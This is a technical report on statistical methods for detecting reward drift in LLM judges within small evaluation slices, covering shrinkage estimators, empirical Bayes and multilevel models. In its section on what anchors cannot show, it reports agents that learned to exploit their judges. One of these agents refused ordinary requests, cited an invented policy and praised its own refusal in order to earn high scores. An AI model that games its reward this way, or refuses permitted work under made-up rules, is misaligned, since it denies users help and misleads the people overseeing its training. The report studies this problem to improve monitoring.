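# Hierarchical shrinkage estimates of reward drift in small evaluation slices

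## Reward drift in a slice and why the sample is small

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by giving each of its outputs a numerical reward and making outputs with high rewards more likely. No program can check the quality of an essay or a piece of advice, and people are too slow and expensive to score every output, so developers use a second model, the judge, to assign the rewards. The judge's scores can move away from human judgement, which is called reward drift. This can happen in only one kind of case, or slice, such as requests in Swahili, while the average over all cases stays the same. Developers who look for drift within slices often have only a few human-scored items for each one. Hierarchical shrinkage makes the estimate for one slice more stable by also using data from the others.

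### How a judge's score becomes the reward

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sorts rewards by source: reward models trained on preference data, rule-based checks such as whether a math answer is correct, and language models that grade outputs directly. In this report, "judge" means either a trained reward model or a language model that grades outputs directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use their own term equally broadly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and their training runs illustrate the mechanics.

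Their judge receives a user's instruction and the agent's output and assigns a grade from 0 to 9. Being a language model, it puts some probability p(x) on every possible grade x, and the reward is the expected grade:

r = Σ x · p(x)

If the judge assigns probability 0.7 to grade 6 and 0.3 to grade 7, the reward is the expected grade, 6.3. The agent writes a group of eight outputs for the same instruction. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes outputs with a positive result more likely.

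Other designs differ in detail. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge marks a single criterion from a scoring guide true or false, and the output earns a fixed weight if the answer is true. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) writes the training objective as the expected judge score minus a penalty for straying from a reference model. In all of these designs, the algorithm learns which outputs are good only from the judge's score.

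Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, the training signal does not change if a judge raises its scores for all eight outputs by the same amount. A shift in the judge's average score is therefore a warning sign, but it harms training only to the extent that it favours some outputs in a group over others. If a developer instead compares scores with a fixed threshold, even a uniform shift changes which outputs pass.

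### Slice, gap and drift

A slice is a defined subset of evaluation items, such as one language, one topic or one type of request. Put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For item i, let J₀(i) be the judge's score at a reference date, Jₜ(i) its score now, and h(i) the human score. The gap is the judge's score minus the human score. Reward drift in a slice is the change in the average gap since the reference date:

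drift = average of (Jₜ − h) now − average of (J₀ − h) at the reference date

Positive drift means that the judge has become more lenient. A judge that was 0.10 too generous at the start and is still 0.10 too generous today is biased but has zero drift.

Developers can collect the data with anchor items or a human audit. An anchor item is a fixed item with a frozen human score, and the current judge rescores the item at intervals. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, a paper on telling a changed judge from a changed product, also requires the developer to draw the anchors before monitoring starts and keep them out of all other calibration. In a human audit, people score a sample of the agent's current outputs, and the developer compares their scores with the judge's.

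On anchors the human score is the same at both dates, so it cancels, and each anchor contributes the simple difference d(i) = Jₜ(i) − J₀(i). The direct estimate of a slice's drift is the mean of these differences over the slice's own n anchors. (The term comes from survey statistics; *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) uses it for a model's average accuracy in each subgroup.)

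The human score cancels out of the arithmetic, but it is still useful because it shows whether a judge has moved toward human opinion or away from it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same frozen research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient than the older one by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the older one had been scoring sound proposals too low. Without human scores, that change could not be distinguished from the judge getting worse.

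### What anchors cannot show

Anchor responses stay fixed, so a shift in their scores means the judge has changed. Li re-scored about 1,500 assistant responses after a real change of judge, from one Gemini model to another, and found mean shifts ranging from −0.008 on correctness to +0.072 on verbosity. A version change can therefore barely affect a judge's scores on one attribute while raising them on another.

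For the same reason, anchors cannot detect changes in the agent's behavior. An agent can learn to produce the outputs that an unchanged judge scores wrongly. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example: a weak judge may accept very long wrong answers as correct, and training on its verdicts then misleads the model. The judge's error rate on long answers has not changed, but the agent now writes more of them.

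Liu and colleagues observed this under controlled conditions. They trained small judges to imitate a larger "gold standard" model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained agents against the small judges. When the judges graded without reasoning first, most agents reached the maximum reward of 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same agents eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the divergence but did not prevent it. The judges were fixed throughout, so a set of anchors would have shown no drift.

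The gold standard in that experiment was itself a language model, and such a judge can also be fooled. Agents trained against judges that reasoned before grading scored highly with both the small judge and the stronger gpt-oss-120b, but researchers who read fresh outputs found a problem that the stronger judge had missed. One agent had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented policy that forbade it, and append a note praising its own refusal. It did so in all 100 examples they inspected. Not every training run includes such a check. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports rising judge scores on training and held-out items but acknowledges that it has no independent measurements of agreement with humans.

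The two measurements fit together. Call the agent's outputs at the reference date "old" and its current ones "new". The drift that fresh audits measure then splits exactly into two parts:

- change in the judge: the average of Jₜ − J₀ over old outputs
- change in the outputs: the average gap of today's judge on new outputs minus its average gap on old ones

Anchors give an estimate of the change in the judge if they are a fair sample of the old outputs. Subtracting this estimate from the audit estimate gives the change in the outputs, but the result carries the noise of both estimates. The estimate of the judge's change can depend on which anchors are used. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, moving from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 made the judge stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on anchors partly constructed to be clean or flawed, but by only 0.11 on a broader pool of proposals.

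### Same items twice, or two separate samples

How precisely a developer can measure drift depends on which of the two methods supplies the data. With anchors, the standard error of the direct estimate is

SE = σ_d / √n

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the item-level changes d(i). With two separate audits, of n outputs at the reference date and n different outputs today, the gaps at the two dates are independent and their variances add:

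SE = √(σ₀²/n + σₜ²/n)

where σ₀ and σₜ are the standard deviations of the gap at each date. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out both formulas for language-model evaluations. The difference between them is a covariance. When the same item is scored twice, a hard item is usually hard both times, and subtraction removes what the two scores share. If the spread is equal at both dates and the two scores have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ). In Li's data the correlation between the old and the new Gemini judge ranged from 0.91, on the accuracy of summaries, to 0.46, on the verbosity of assistant responses. At 0.91 pairing would cut the standard error to 30% of its unpaired value; at 0.46, to 73%.

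Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, using the pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 6 percentage points to 4. The example uses right-or-wrong answers, and judge scores may behave differently, but the covariance works the same way.

Audits need many more human scores than anchors to reach the same precision, which matters when human scores are scarce. Suppose that σ_d is 0.20 and that the gap between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.30 at both dates. Sixteen anchors give a standard error of 0.05. Two audits of 16 outputs each give 0.106, and reaching 0.05 would take 72 human-scored outputs at each date. Each audit also needs new human scores, while the anchors need human scoring only once. However, only audits can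 reveal an agent that has learned to exploit the judge, so anchors cannot replace them.

### Why the number of items stays low

The most obvious reason the sample is small is that human grading is expensive and time-consuming. *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives this as the reason evaluators moved to automated graders. The same page lists biases that studies have attributed to those graders, including a preference for longer outputs and for outputs from models of their own family. Human scores are needed to catch such errors, so another model's scores are a poor substitute.

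Samples are even smaller when the slice is rare. If a slice accounts for one output in 200, a random audit of 1,000 outputs contains about five from that slice, and getting 16 would take an audit of about 3,200. A developer can search for the rare cases, but a person or a program first has to recognise them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), which presents a tool for sorting items into slices by their meaning, points out that many plausible slices are hard to obtain without human annotation. A developer can also write synthetic items for a small slice, but these are somewhat less realistic and people still have to score them.

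Combining attributes also multiplies the number of slices. Ten languages, eight topics and five request types make 400 slices, and 16 anchors in each would require 6,400 human-scored items. Real audits easily reach hundreds of slices. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which audits how language models treat people with different combinations of personal attributes, uses 738 subgroups. Each additional attribute spreads the same human scoring effort over more slices.

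Language models appear to be least accurate as substitutes for human raters in the cells with the least human data. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that when a language model predicted how particular demographic groups would rate items, its error rose steadily as the groups became more specific and generally rose as they became rarer.

### More calls are not more items

A developer with 16 anchors could easily call the judge ten times on each and collect 160 scores, but the sample would still contain only 16 items. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show the effect of counting repeated runs as separate items, using simulated agents that attempt 20 tasks 20 times each. The average success rate is 0.4825 however the 400 results are grouped. Its standard error is 0.073 if the tasks are the units, but 0.025, about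 a third of the correct value, if every run counts as a separate task. More runs per task shrink the incorrect standard error toward zero, while the correct one levels off because there are still only 20 tasks.

The argument carries over with anchors in place of tasks and judge calls in place of runs. Let v be the variance of the true change from item to item, c the variance that the judge's randomness adds to the measured change when it scores each item once per date, and K the number of calls per item at each date. Then

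SE² = (v + c/K) / n

Extra calls reduce c/K but do not change v. Suppose that v and c are both 0.02, which makes the single-call standard deviation 0.20. Ten calls per anchor then lower the standard error from 0.050 to 0.037, and no number of calls can bring it below 0.035. An analyst who treated the 160 calls as 160 items would report a standard error of 0.016. Repeated calls are still worthwhile where c is large, and Wang found that the randomness of a model's answers typically adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. A developer can measure c for a particular judge by calling it several times on each anchor on the same day.

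Near-copies among the anchors raise the same problem as repeated calls. Zhang and Yang had 62 versions of their proposals with disguised titles and counted them as rewrites, not as additional samples. For data with such clusters, the model-comparison library *evalci* (2026) computes uncertainty by resampling whole clusters instead of single scores.

### Forty slices, one of them drifting

Consider an evaluation with these properties:

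| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Slices | 40 |
| Anchors per slice | 16 |
| Standard deviation of item-level change | 0.20 |
| Standard error of each direct estimate | 0.20/√16 = 0.05 |
| True drift in one slice | 0.15 |
| True drift in the other 39 | 0 |
| Alarm limit for a slice's estimated drift | 0.05 |

If each observed drift equals the true one, the drift in the affected slice is 0.15, which is three standard errors from zero and three times the alarm limit. The average over all 40 slices moves by 0.15/40 = 0.00375. The standard error of that average is 0.05/√40 = 0.0079, so the movement is less than half a standard error, too small to notice in the average.

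Averaging over S equal slices divides one slice's drift by S but divides the standard error by only √S, so the ratio of signal to noise falls by a factor of √S, here from 3 to 0.47. The one slice would have to drift by 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1, to move the average by two standard errors. A single slice could never trigger an alarm set at 0.05 on the average, since even the largest possible drift, 1, moves the average by only 0.025.

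Shifts in opposite directions can also offset each other in an average. The Gemma judge's shift of 0.11 standard deviations on the pool was too small to distinguish from zero. But when Zhang and Yang split the proposals into thirds by the human reviewers' overall scores, the new version was stricter by 0.80 on the weakest third and more lenient by 0.20 and 0.43 on the middle and strongest thirds. Li observed dilution when monitoring a product's quality. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in a single topic at any of three sampling rates, while one that tested each topic separately did.

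Checking each of the 40 direct estimates separately would flag the drifting slice about 98% of the time, assuming normally distributed sampling error and a limit of 0.05. But each of the 39 stable slices also has a 16% chance of exceeding that limit through sampling error alone, which amounts to about six false alarms per review. Each false alarm sends people to re-score outputs in a slice that has not drifted. Shrinkage reduces these false alarms by pulling every slice's estimate toward the others, but it also lowers the drifting slice's estimate of 0.15.

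## How partial pooling weighs a slice against the rest

A developer with 40 direct estimates could report each one unchanged, which statisticians call no pooling, but this would keep the false alarms. Complete pooling assumes that every slice has the same drift and gives them all the overall mean, which would hide the slice that is drifting. Partial pooling places each slice's estimate somewhere between its direct estimate and the overall mean. The textbook chapter *Multilevel Linear Models* describes multilevel regression as this kind of compromise. How far an estimate moves toward the mean depends on how noisy the slice's own data are and how much the true drift varies between slices.

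### The normal model

Let y be a slice's direct estimate, θ its true drift and s the standard error of y. If the sampling error is roughly normal, then

y | θ ~ N(θ, s²)

where N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and the vertical bar means "given". With s = 0.05 and a true drift of 0.15, y will usually fall between 0.05 and 0.25.

The model also treats the true drifts as draws from a common distribution:

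θ ~ N(μ, τ²)

The model assumes that the slices' true drifts come from a common distribution with mean μ and between-slice variance τ². Without this assumption, 39 slices near zero would give no information about the fortieth.

Bayes' rule combines the two lines. Given y, the probability density of θ is proportional to the product of the two normal densities:

exp[ −(y − θ)²/(2s²) − (θ − μ)²/(2τ²) ]

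The exponent is quadratic in θ, so the result is again a normal distribution. Expanding the squares gives θ² the coefficient −½(1/s² + 1/τ²) and θ the coefficient y/s² + μ/τ². The mean of the distribution is (y/s² + μ/τ²) divided by (1/s² + 1/τ²), which simplifies to

shrinkage estimate = w·y + (1 − w)·μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The data weight w is the share of the estimate that comes from the slice's own anchors, and the variance of θ given y is w·s². If μ is 0 and τ and s are both 0.05, then w is 0.5, a direct estimate of 0.15 shrinks to 0.075, and the standard deviation falls from 0.05 to 0.035.

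Since s² = σ_d²/n for a slice with n anchors, the weight can also take the form

w = n / (n + σ_d²/τ²)

The ratio σ_d²/τ² is the number of anchors at which a slice's own data receive half the weight. With σ_d at 0.20, as in the example, the weights are:

| Anchors in the slice | τ = 0.02 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

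Slices with few anchors therefore move furthest toward the mean, and this can change their order. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, applied a version of this model to toxoplasmosis infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador, using blood samples from 5,171 people. They measured each rate relative to the rate expected from the ages of the people sampled. The city with the highest rate, 0.293, had a standard error of 0.304, and its estimate fell to 0.035, which dropped it to twelfth place. The city with the second-highest rate, 0.214, had a standard error of 0.039, and its estimate fell only to 0.192, which put it in first place.

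### Estimating the between-slice variance

Nobody knows τ² in advance. Empirical Bayes methods estimate it from the same direct estimates that they are about to shrink. True differences and sampling error both spread the direct estimates out, and since the two are independent, their variances add. If V is the observed variance of the direct estimates across slices and all slices have the same standard error, then

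estimate of τ² = V − s², or zero if the difference is negative

In the 40-slice example, V averages 0.00306, of which sampling error accounts for 0.0025. The remaining 0.00056 implies a τ of about 0.024 and a w of 0.18. That weight shrinks a direct estimate of 0.15 to about 0.03, which is below the alarm limit of 0.05, so shrinkage can hide a drifting slice.

This estimate of τ² is very noisy. Even if no slice had drifted, V would vary from review to review with a standard deviation of about 0.00057, as much as the whole excess. In about one review in five, V would fall below s² by chance despite the drifting slice. The estimate of τ² would then be zero, and every slice's estimate would equal the overall mean.

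The average increase in error from not knowing τ² can still be modest. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, calculates that for ten units with τ equal to s, the expected total squared error is only 20% higher than it would be if τ were known. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a chapter from another textbook, gives a similar calculation for 20 units with both μ and τ unknown. The expected total squared error, in units of the squared standard error, is 20 for the direct estimates, 11.5 for empirical Bayes and 10 when both values are known. Both results are averages over true values that follow the model's normal distribution.

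A simple empirical Bayes analysis treats its estimate of τ² as exact, which makes its intervals too narrow. A fully Bayesian analysis gives μ and τ their own prior probability distributions and updates them along with the drifts. Suppose the data are compatible with any τ between 0 and 0.05, so that the weight on a slice's own data could be anything from 0 to 0.5. With μ near zero, the estimate for a slice observed at 0.15 could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.075. The fully Bayesian estimate averages over these possibilities, weighted by their probability, and its interval is wider because the estimate changes with τ.

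For the case where μ is zero, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* contains an approximation to the corrected variance. Let z be the slice's direct estimate in standard errors and N the number of other slices. In units of s², the variance is

w + (2/(N − 2)) · [(1 − w)·z]²

The second term is the uncertainty about τ, and it grows with the square of the distance that shrinkage moves the estimate. With 17 other slices and w = 0.21, including this term makes the interval 1.2 times as long for a slice one standard error from the mean and 2.1 times as long for a slice three standard errors away. An analysis that ignores the uncertainty about τ is therefore most overconfident about extreme slices, which matter most to someone looking for drift.

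### What James and Stein proved

So far the case for shrinkage has rested on the assumption that the true drifts come from a common distribution. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, proved a result that does not need it. Take any k fixed true values, related or not, and measure each one with independent normal error of the same known variance s². Let S be the sum of the squared measurements. For k of at least three, the estimates

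(1 − (k − 2)·s²/S) · y

have a lower expected total squared error than the direct estimates, whatever the true values are. The factor in front of y is an empirical Bayes estimate of w, with zero as the target.

An analyst can also shrink toward the observed mean of the measurements. The constant then becomes k − 3, S becomes the sum of squares around that mean, and the guarantee requires at least four units, because estimating the mean uses one degree of freedom.

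The proof leads to a short formula for the error. With s = 1 and zero as the target, the expected total squared error is

k − (k − 2)² · E[1/S]

where E denotes an expected value. The direct estimates have an expected total of k, so shrinkage wins whenever the subtracted term is positive. At k = 2 the term vanishes. With only one or two means, no method can match the direct estimates everywhere and beat them somewhere.

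Sampling error makes a group of direct estimates more spread out than the true values, and shrinkage removes some of this excess. Shrinkage helps more when the true values are closer to the target. If they all equal the target, the expected total error is 2 instead of k, and it rises toward k as they move away. Efron and Morris give an upper bound on this error for shrinkage toward the observed mean. In the 40-slice example, their bound is 10.1 squared standard errors, compared with 40 for the direct estimates, so shrinkage reduces the expected total error by at least about three quarters.

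Real drift data only roughly meet the theorem's conditions. A developer has to estimate s from the anchors, and James and Stein cover a common unknown variance, provided that its estimate is independent of the measurements. They also state, without proof, that a similar improvement is possible for many non-normal errors, though they had no explicit formula to recommend. Slices with different numbers of anchors have different standard errors, which the simple formula does not allow. The method used for the Salvadoran cities generalizes the formula to unequal standard errors.

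### Eighteen baseball players

To test the theorem, Efron and Morris used the first 45 at-bats of 18 major league baseball players in the 1970 season to predict their batting averages for the rest of it. They treated the actual averages over the rest of the season as the true values. A batting average is hits divided by at-bats (turns at batting that count toward the average). They chose players with exactly 45 at-bats so that the sampling variances would be nearly equal, and included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, as a hard case for the method.

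They first transformed the averages to a scale on which each has a sampling variance close to 1. The estimated data weight was 0.209, which means that the variance from luck in 45 at-bats was almost four times the variance in true ability. Five of the players, converted back to batting averages, show the effect:

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrinkage estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
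| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| E. Rodriguez | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.226 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.200 |

On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the direct estimates and 5.01 for the shrinkage estimates, a ratio of 3.5. The "true" values were also noisy, since Alvis had only 70 further at-bats, but Efron and Morris note that correcting for this would favour shrinkage even more. They also say they considered only the three examples in their paper, so they are less likely to have picked a lucky one.

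Shrinkage moved the estimates closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players and further from it for the other three, including Clemente and Rodriguez. Rodriguez was not an extreme hitter, but his early average happened to be almost exactly right, so any movement toward the mean made it worse.

The theorem allows such losses because it guarantees a lower expected total error over all units, not a lower error for any particular unit. According to Efron and Morris, the expected squared error for a single unit can be as much as k/4 times that of its direct estimate, or ten times with 40 slices. A developer can therefore rely on the theorem for an accurate overall picture of drift, but not for catching every drifting slice.

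### Pass/fail scores

Some judges only pass or fail an output. The change on an anchor is then 1 if the verdict moves from fail to pass, −1 if it moves from pass to fail, and 0 otherwise. The normal model works poorly with only a few such values. If none of a slice's 16 verdicts has changed, both the direct estimate and its estimated standard error are zero. The formula would then set w to 1, treating 16 anchors as conclusive evidence that the slice has not drifted.

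A beta-binomial model avoids this problem. Suppose that x of a slice's n anchors have moved from fail to pass, and let p be the true rate of such moves:

x | p ~ Binomial(n, p)

p ~ Beta(α, β)

The beta distribution covers the values between 0 and 1. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it becomes narrower as α + β grows. After the data, the mean of p is

(α + x)/(α + β + n) = w·(x/n) + (1 − w)·α/(α + β), with w = n/(n + α + β)

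The estimate is again a weighted average of the slice's own rate and the common mean. α + β acts like that many extra anchors added to every slice. With α = 2 and β = 38, the common mean is 0.05, and w, the weight on the slice's own rate, is 0.29 for 16 anchors. A slice where four anchors moved has a raw rate of 0.25 and an estimate of 0.107, while a slice where none moved has an estimate of 0.036 instead of zero.

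Drift is the rate of moves from fail to pass minus the rate of moves from pass to fail, so a full model needs three outcomes, the two moves and no change. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) use a beta-binomial model to estimate a model's accuracy on each task of a benchmark, and learn α and β from all the tasks. For data with several categories, they point to the standard extension, which replaces the binomial distribution with a multinomial and the beta with a Dirichlet.

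The priors on α and β need to be chosen carefully when slices are small. Longjohn and colleagues give each an exponential prior with a rate of 1/10,000, intending to allow a wide range of values. Each prior has a mean of 10,000, so the prior mean of α + β is 20,000. At that value, a slice with 16 anchors would have a w below 0.001. Data from large benchmark tasks with clearly different accuracies can outweigh this prior, but 16 anchors per slice might not be enough.

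The simulated example shows how strongly a prior can affect a result. Two models answer three sets of questions containing 200, 10,000 and 20,000 items. Model A's true accuracy is 0.5 on every set, while model B's is 0.525 on the smallest set and 0.5 on the others. Resampling the data gives a 95% interval for the difference in average accuracy that includes zero. The hierarchical model gives a narrower interval that excludes zero and correctly favours B. But its priors are centred on 0.5 for A and 0.525 for B, each with the weight of about 4,000 items. The data from the smallest set therefore get a weight of only 0.05, and the prior for B is already centred on its true accuracy there. The narrower interval is therefore not evidence that pooling across tasks found the difference.

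### HiBayES and multilevel regression

Evaluations often have more than one level of grouping. A multilevel regression gives each level its own effects and its own between-group variance, and therefore its own data weight. For pass/fail scores, the model adds the effects on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps the resulting probability between 0 and 1. A model for drift could include separate effects for language, topic and request type. The estimate for legal advice in Swahili would then draw on data from other Swahili slices and from legal advice in other languages.

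*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package from AISI for fitting such models to AI evaluations. The analyst specifies the levels, for example repeated attempts within questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains. The software then draws thousands of samples from the joint distribution of all the unknowns, including the between-group variances, so the analysis is fully Bayesian. The three published examples estimate how well models perform on tasks, and none measures drift in a judge.

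The first example estimates the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates, 0.47 for coding (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85), are close to the raw averages. The overall figure changes much more. Averaging all the questions gives about 0.78, because 84% of them are reasoning questions, while the hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the two domain scores would give much the same correction, but they consider the standard error of that average unreliable.

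The paper also reports that its intervals are wider than the conventional error bars and attributes this to shrinkage. But its plots compare 95% intervals with error bars of one standard error, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide by definition. Conventional 95% intervals calculated from the same counts run from 0.44 to 0.50 and from 0.83 to 0.85. These are almost identical to the hierarchical intervals, so pooling hardly affected either domain.

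In the second example, Luettgau and colleagues compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, under both conventional tests and the hierarchical model. They propose treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. That rule would be dangerous for small slices, because an interval based on four anchors can be wide enough to contain almost any other, which reflects a lack of data rather than an absence of drift.

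The third example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task and 11,650 results. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1. A beta-binomial regression, which allows this extra variation, was expected to predict new data better than a plain binomial one. The estimates suggest that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hardest tasks. Every regression in the comparison used partial pooling, so the example supports using the beta-binomial distribution but does not test pooling.

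The UK AI Security Institute promises reliable evaluation with smaller datasets in its *HiBayES* announcement, and the paper claims robust estimates from fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The three examples do not test this claim directly. The first two have at least 257 questions per group, and none compares estimates from a small sample with a known or better-measured value. The baseball data remain stronger evidence for pooling small samples because the predictions could be checked against later results.

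The default choices in the software's examples would matter far more with small slices. In the first example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains is half-normal with scale 0.1, in log-odds, and the data easily outweighed it because each domain had over a thousand questions. A slice with 16 pass/fail items and a pass rate near one half has a sampling variance of about 0.25 in log-odds, so a between-slice standard deviation of 0.1 gives a w of 0.04. For such a slice, the prior implies a 95% probability that w is below 0.14. Data from forty slices could shift w if many of them differed, but one drifting slice would shift it much less. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating from the priors before fitting a model. A developer monitoring drift can use the same step to see what w the priors imply at the actual number of anchors.

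## Small-area estimation and the choice of what to shrink toward

The methods described so far pull every slice toward the same overall mean. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when few people in a place answer a survey, and they often shrink each place's estimate toward its own target. A national survey may include enough families to estimate a country's child poverty rate but only a handful from one county. Statisticians call such a county a small area because its sample is small, even if the county is large.

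The US Census Bureau estimates the share of children aged 5 to 17 living in poverty for states, counties and school districts, and governments use the figures to allocate funds. In *Benchmarking Priors*, Bhowmick, Roy and colleagues (2026) model the 1999 state rates using food stamp participation, the share of people who file no tax return, a child poverty rate calculated from tax returns, and a residual from a similar model of the 1990 census. A noisy state estimate then moves toward the rate predicted by that state's own records, not toward the national rate. A developer who knows which features of an evaluation slice are associated with reward drift can choose shrinkage targets in the same way.

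### Direct, synthetic and composite estimates

A synthetic estimate is the value predicted for a slice by a regression fitted to all the slices, using known features such as language as predictors. It varies little from sample to sample because many slices contribute to it, but it is wrong for any slice that differs from what its features predict. A composite estimate is a weighted average of the direct and synthetic estimates.

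The standard way to set the weights is a model that Fay and Herriot published in 1979. In the notation used above, with y for a slice's direct estimate and θ for its true drift,

y = θ + e, where e ~ N(0, s²)

θ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + u, where u ~ N(0, A)

The x's are the slice's features and the β's are coefficients that all slices share. The term e is sampling error, and u is the part of the true drift that the features do not explain. The analyst treats s as known and estimates the β's and A from the data. Write m for the regression's prediction, β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. The same algebra as before gives

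composite estimate = w·y + (1 − w)·m, with w = A/(A + s²)

With no features, m is the overall mean, A is the between-slice variance τ², and the formula reduces to the shrinkage estimate in the previous section. Useful features make A smaller than τ². The slice's own data then get less weight, because the regression predicts the slice's drift more accurately.

Suppose ten of the 40 slices are in languages with little training text, and the judge has drifted by 0.12 in those ten and not at all in the other 30. Each direct estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The overall mean is 0.03, τ is 0.052 and w is 0.52, so shrinkage toward the overall mean turns a direct estimate of 0.12 into 0.077. If the developer adds a yes/no feature for those languages, the regression predicts 0.12 for the ten slices, with a standard error of 0.05/√10 = 0.016. The feature explains all the variation in drift between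 slices, so A is zero. The composite estimate therefore keeps the full drift of 0.12 and has less than a third of the direct estimate's standard error.

The feature is much less useful if only one of the ten languages has drifted, by 0.15. The regression then predicts 0.015 for all ten, and w is about 0.18. The composite estimate for the drifting slice is 0.039, compared with 0.030 when the target is the overall mean. Both are below the alarm limit of 0.05. To do better, the developer would need a feature that singles out the drifting slice, and choosing one usually requires already suspecting that slice.

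### A test on language-model accuracy

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, by Riccardo Fogliato and three colleagues, was to their knowledge the first broad test of composite estimates on language models. They tested four small open models on a dozen multiple-choice datasets and divided the questions into subgroups by topic, task or similarity of wording. They replaced Fay and Herriot's linear regression with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Its inputs were numerical representations of the questions' text, the models' confidence in their answers, and indicators for the model and the task. They fitted the regression on one half of the data and applied it to the other, so that a subgroup's noise would not affect its own target.

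They drew a sample from each dataset, with at least ten questions in each of the larger subgroups. They calculated direct, regression and composite estimates of each subgroup's accuracy and compared them with its accuracy on the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000 times. The composite estimates had an average squared error about 30% lower than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the regression estimates.

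In a second experiment, every subgroup had the same number of questions. The table shows typical squared errors across the datasets, relative to the direct estimate:

| Questions per subgroup | Regression | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The squared error of a direct estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of questions, so these ratios convert into sample sizes. A composite estimate from 10 questions is about as precise as a direct estimate from 12, and one from 50 questions is about as precise as a direct estimate from 58. This reduction is useful where each item needs a human score, but it is too small for four anchors to replace 40. The regression compares less well with the direct estimate as samples grow, because more questions per subgroup make the direct estimate more precise but do not remove the regression's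 bias.

Fogliato and colleagues tested which features mattered by removing them one group at a time. Accuracy fell most without the model indicators and the confidence scores, while removing the text representations and task features made little difference. The regression had mostly learned how good each model was overall, and its predictions for one model hardly varied between tasks. The researchers expect plain James–Stein shrinkage toward a common mean to do about as well in such cases. A description of a slice's content may therefore not predict how far the judge has drifted there.

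The composite estimate was not always the most accurate. On the BIG-bench tasks that require an exact text match, the average squared error was 0.0010 for the direct estimates, 0.0195 for the regression and 0.0016 for the composite. Most BIG-bench subgroups are large, so the direct estimates were already precise and the regression could improve them little. The composite may also have done worse because the method uses a single value of A for all subgroups. If the regression is close in most subgroups and far off in a few, the average error is moderate, and the composite gives too much weight to the regression in those few. The same problem arises when one slice among 40 drifts.

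The number of subgroups matters too. The composite was at least as precise as both alternatives on six of eight tabular prediction tasks. On the other two, which had fewer than ten subgroups each, the regression alone did better, perhaps because so few subgroups gave a poor estimate of A.

One of the smaller experiments resembles judge monitoring. The language model Mistral 7B scored captions that another model had written for 5,000 photographs, and the task was to estimate its average score in each of about 40 image clusters. The composite estimates had 80% lower squared error than the direct ones. But that error was measured against the judge's own average scores, and there were no human scores to compare them with.

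These experiments all measured levels of performance, not drift. Accuracy levels differ widely between models, and a confidence score helps to predict them. Drift may be near zero in almost every slice and large in one, for reasons that no recorded feature reflects. The experiments also judged estimates by their average error over subgroups, and Fogliato and colleagues warn against minimising that average if only some of the subgroups matter.

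### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues proposed a different way to combine a slice's own data with a regression in 2024. Their method, structured regression, puts the slice itself among the features. Each slice gets its own coefficient b, and a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients (the lasso) keeps most of them at zero. If the common mean m is fixed and there are no other features, the method chooses each b to minimise

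(y − m − b)²/s² + P·|b|

where P sets the strength of the penalty. The solution moves y toward m by P·s²/2, or all the way to m if the distance is shorter than that. Fay and Herriot's model removes a fixed proportion of the distance instead.

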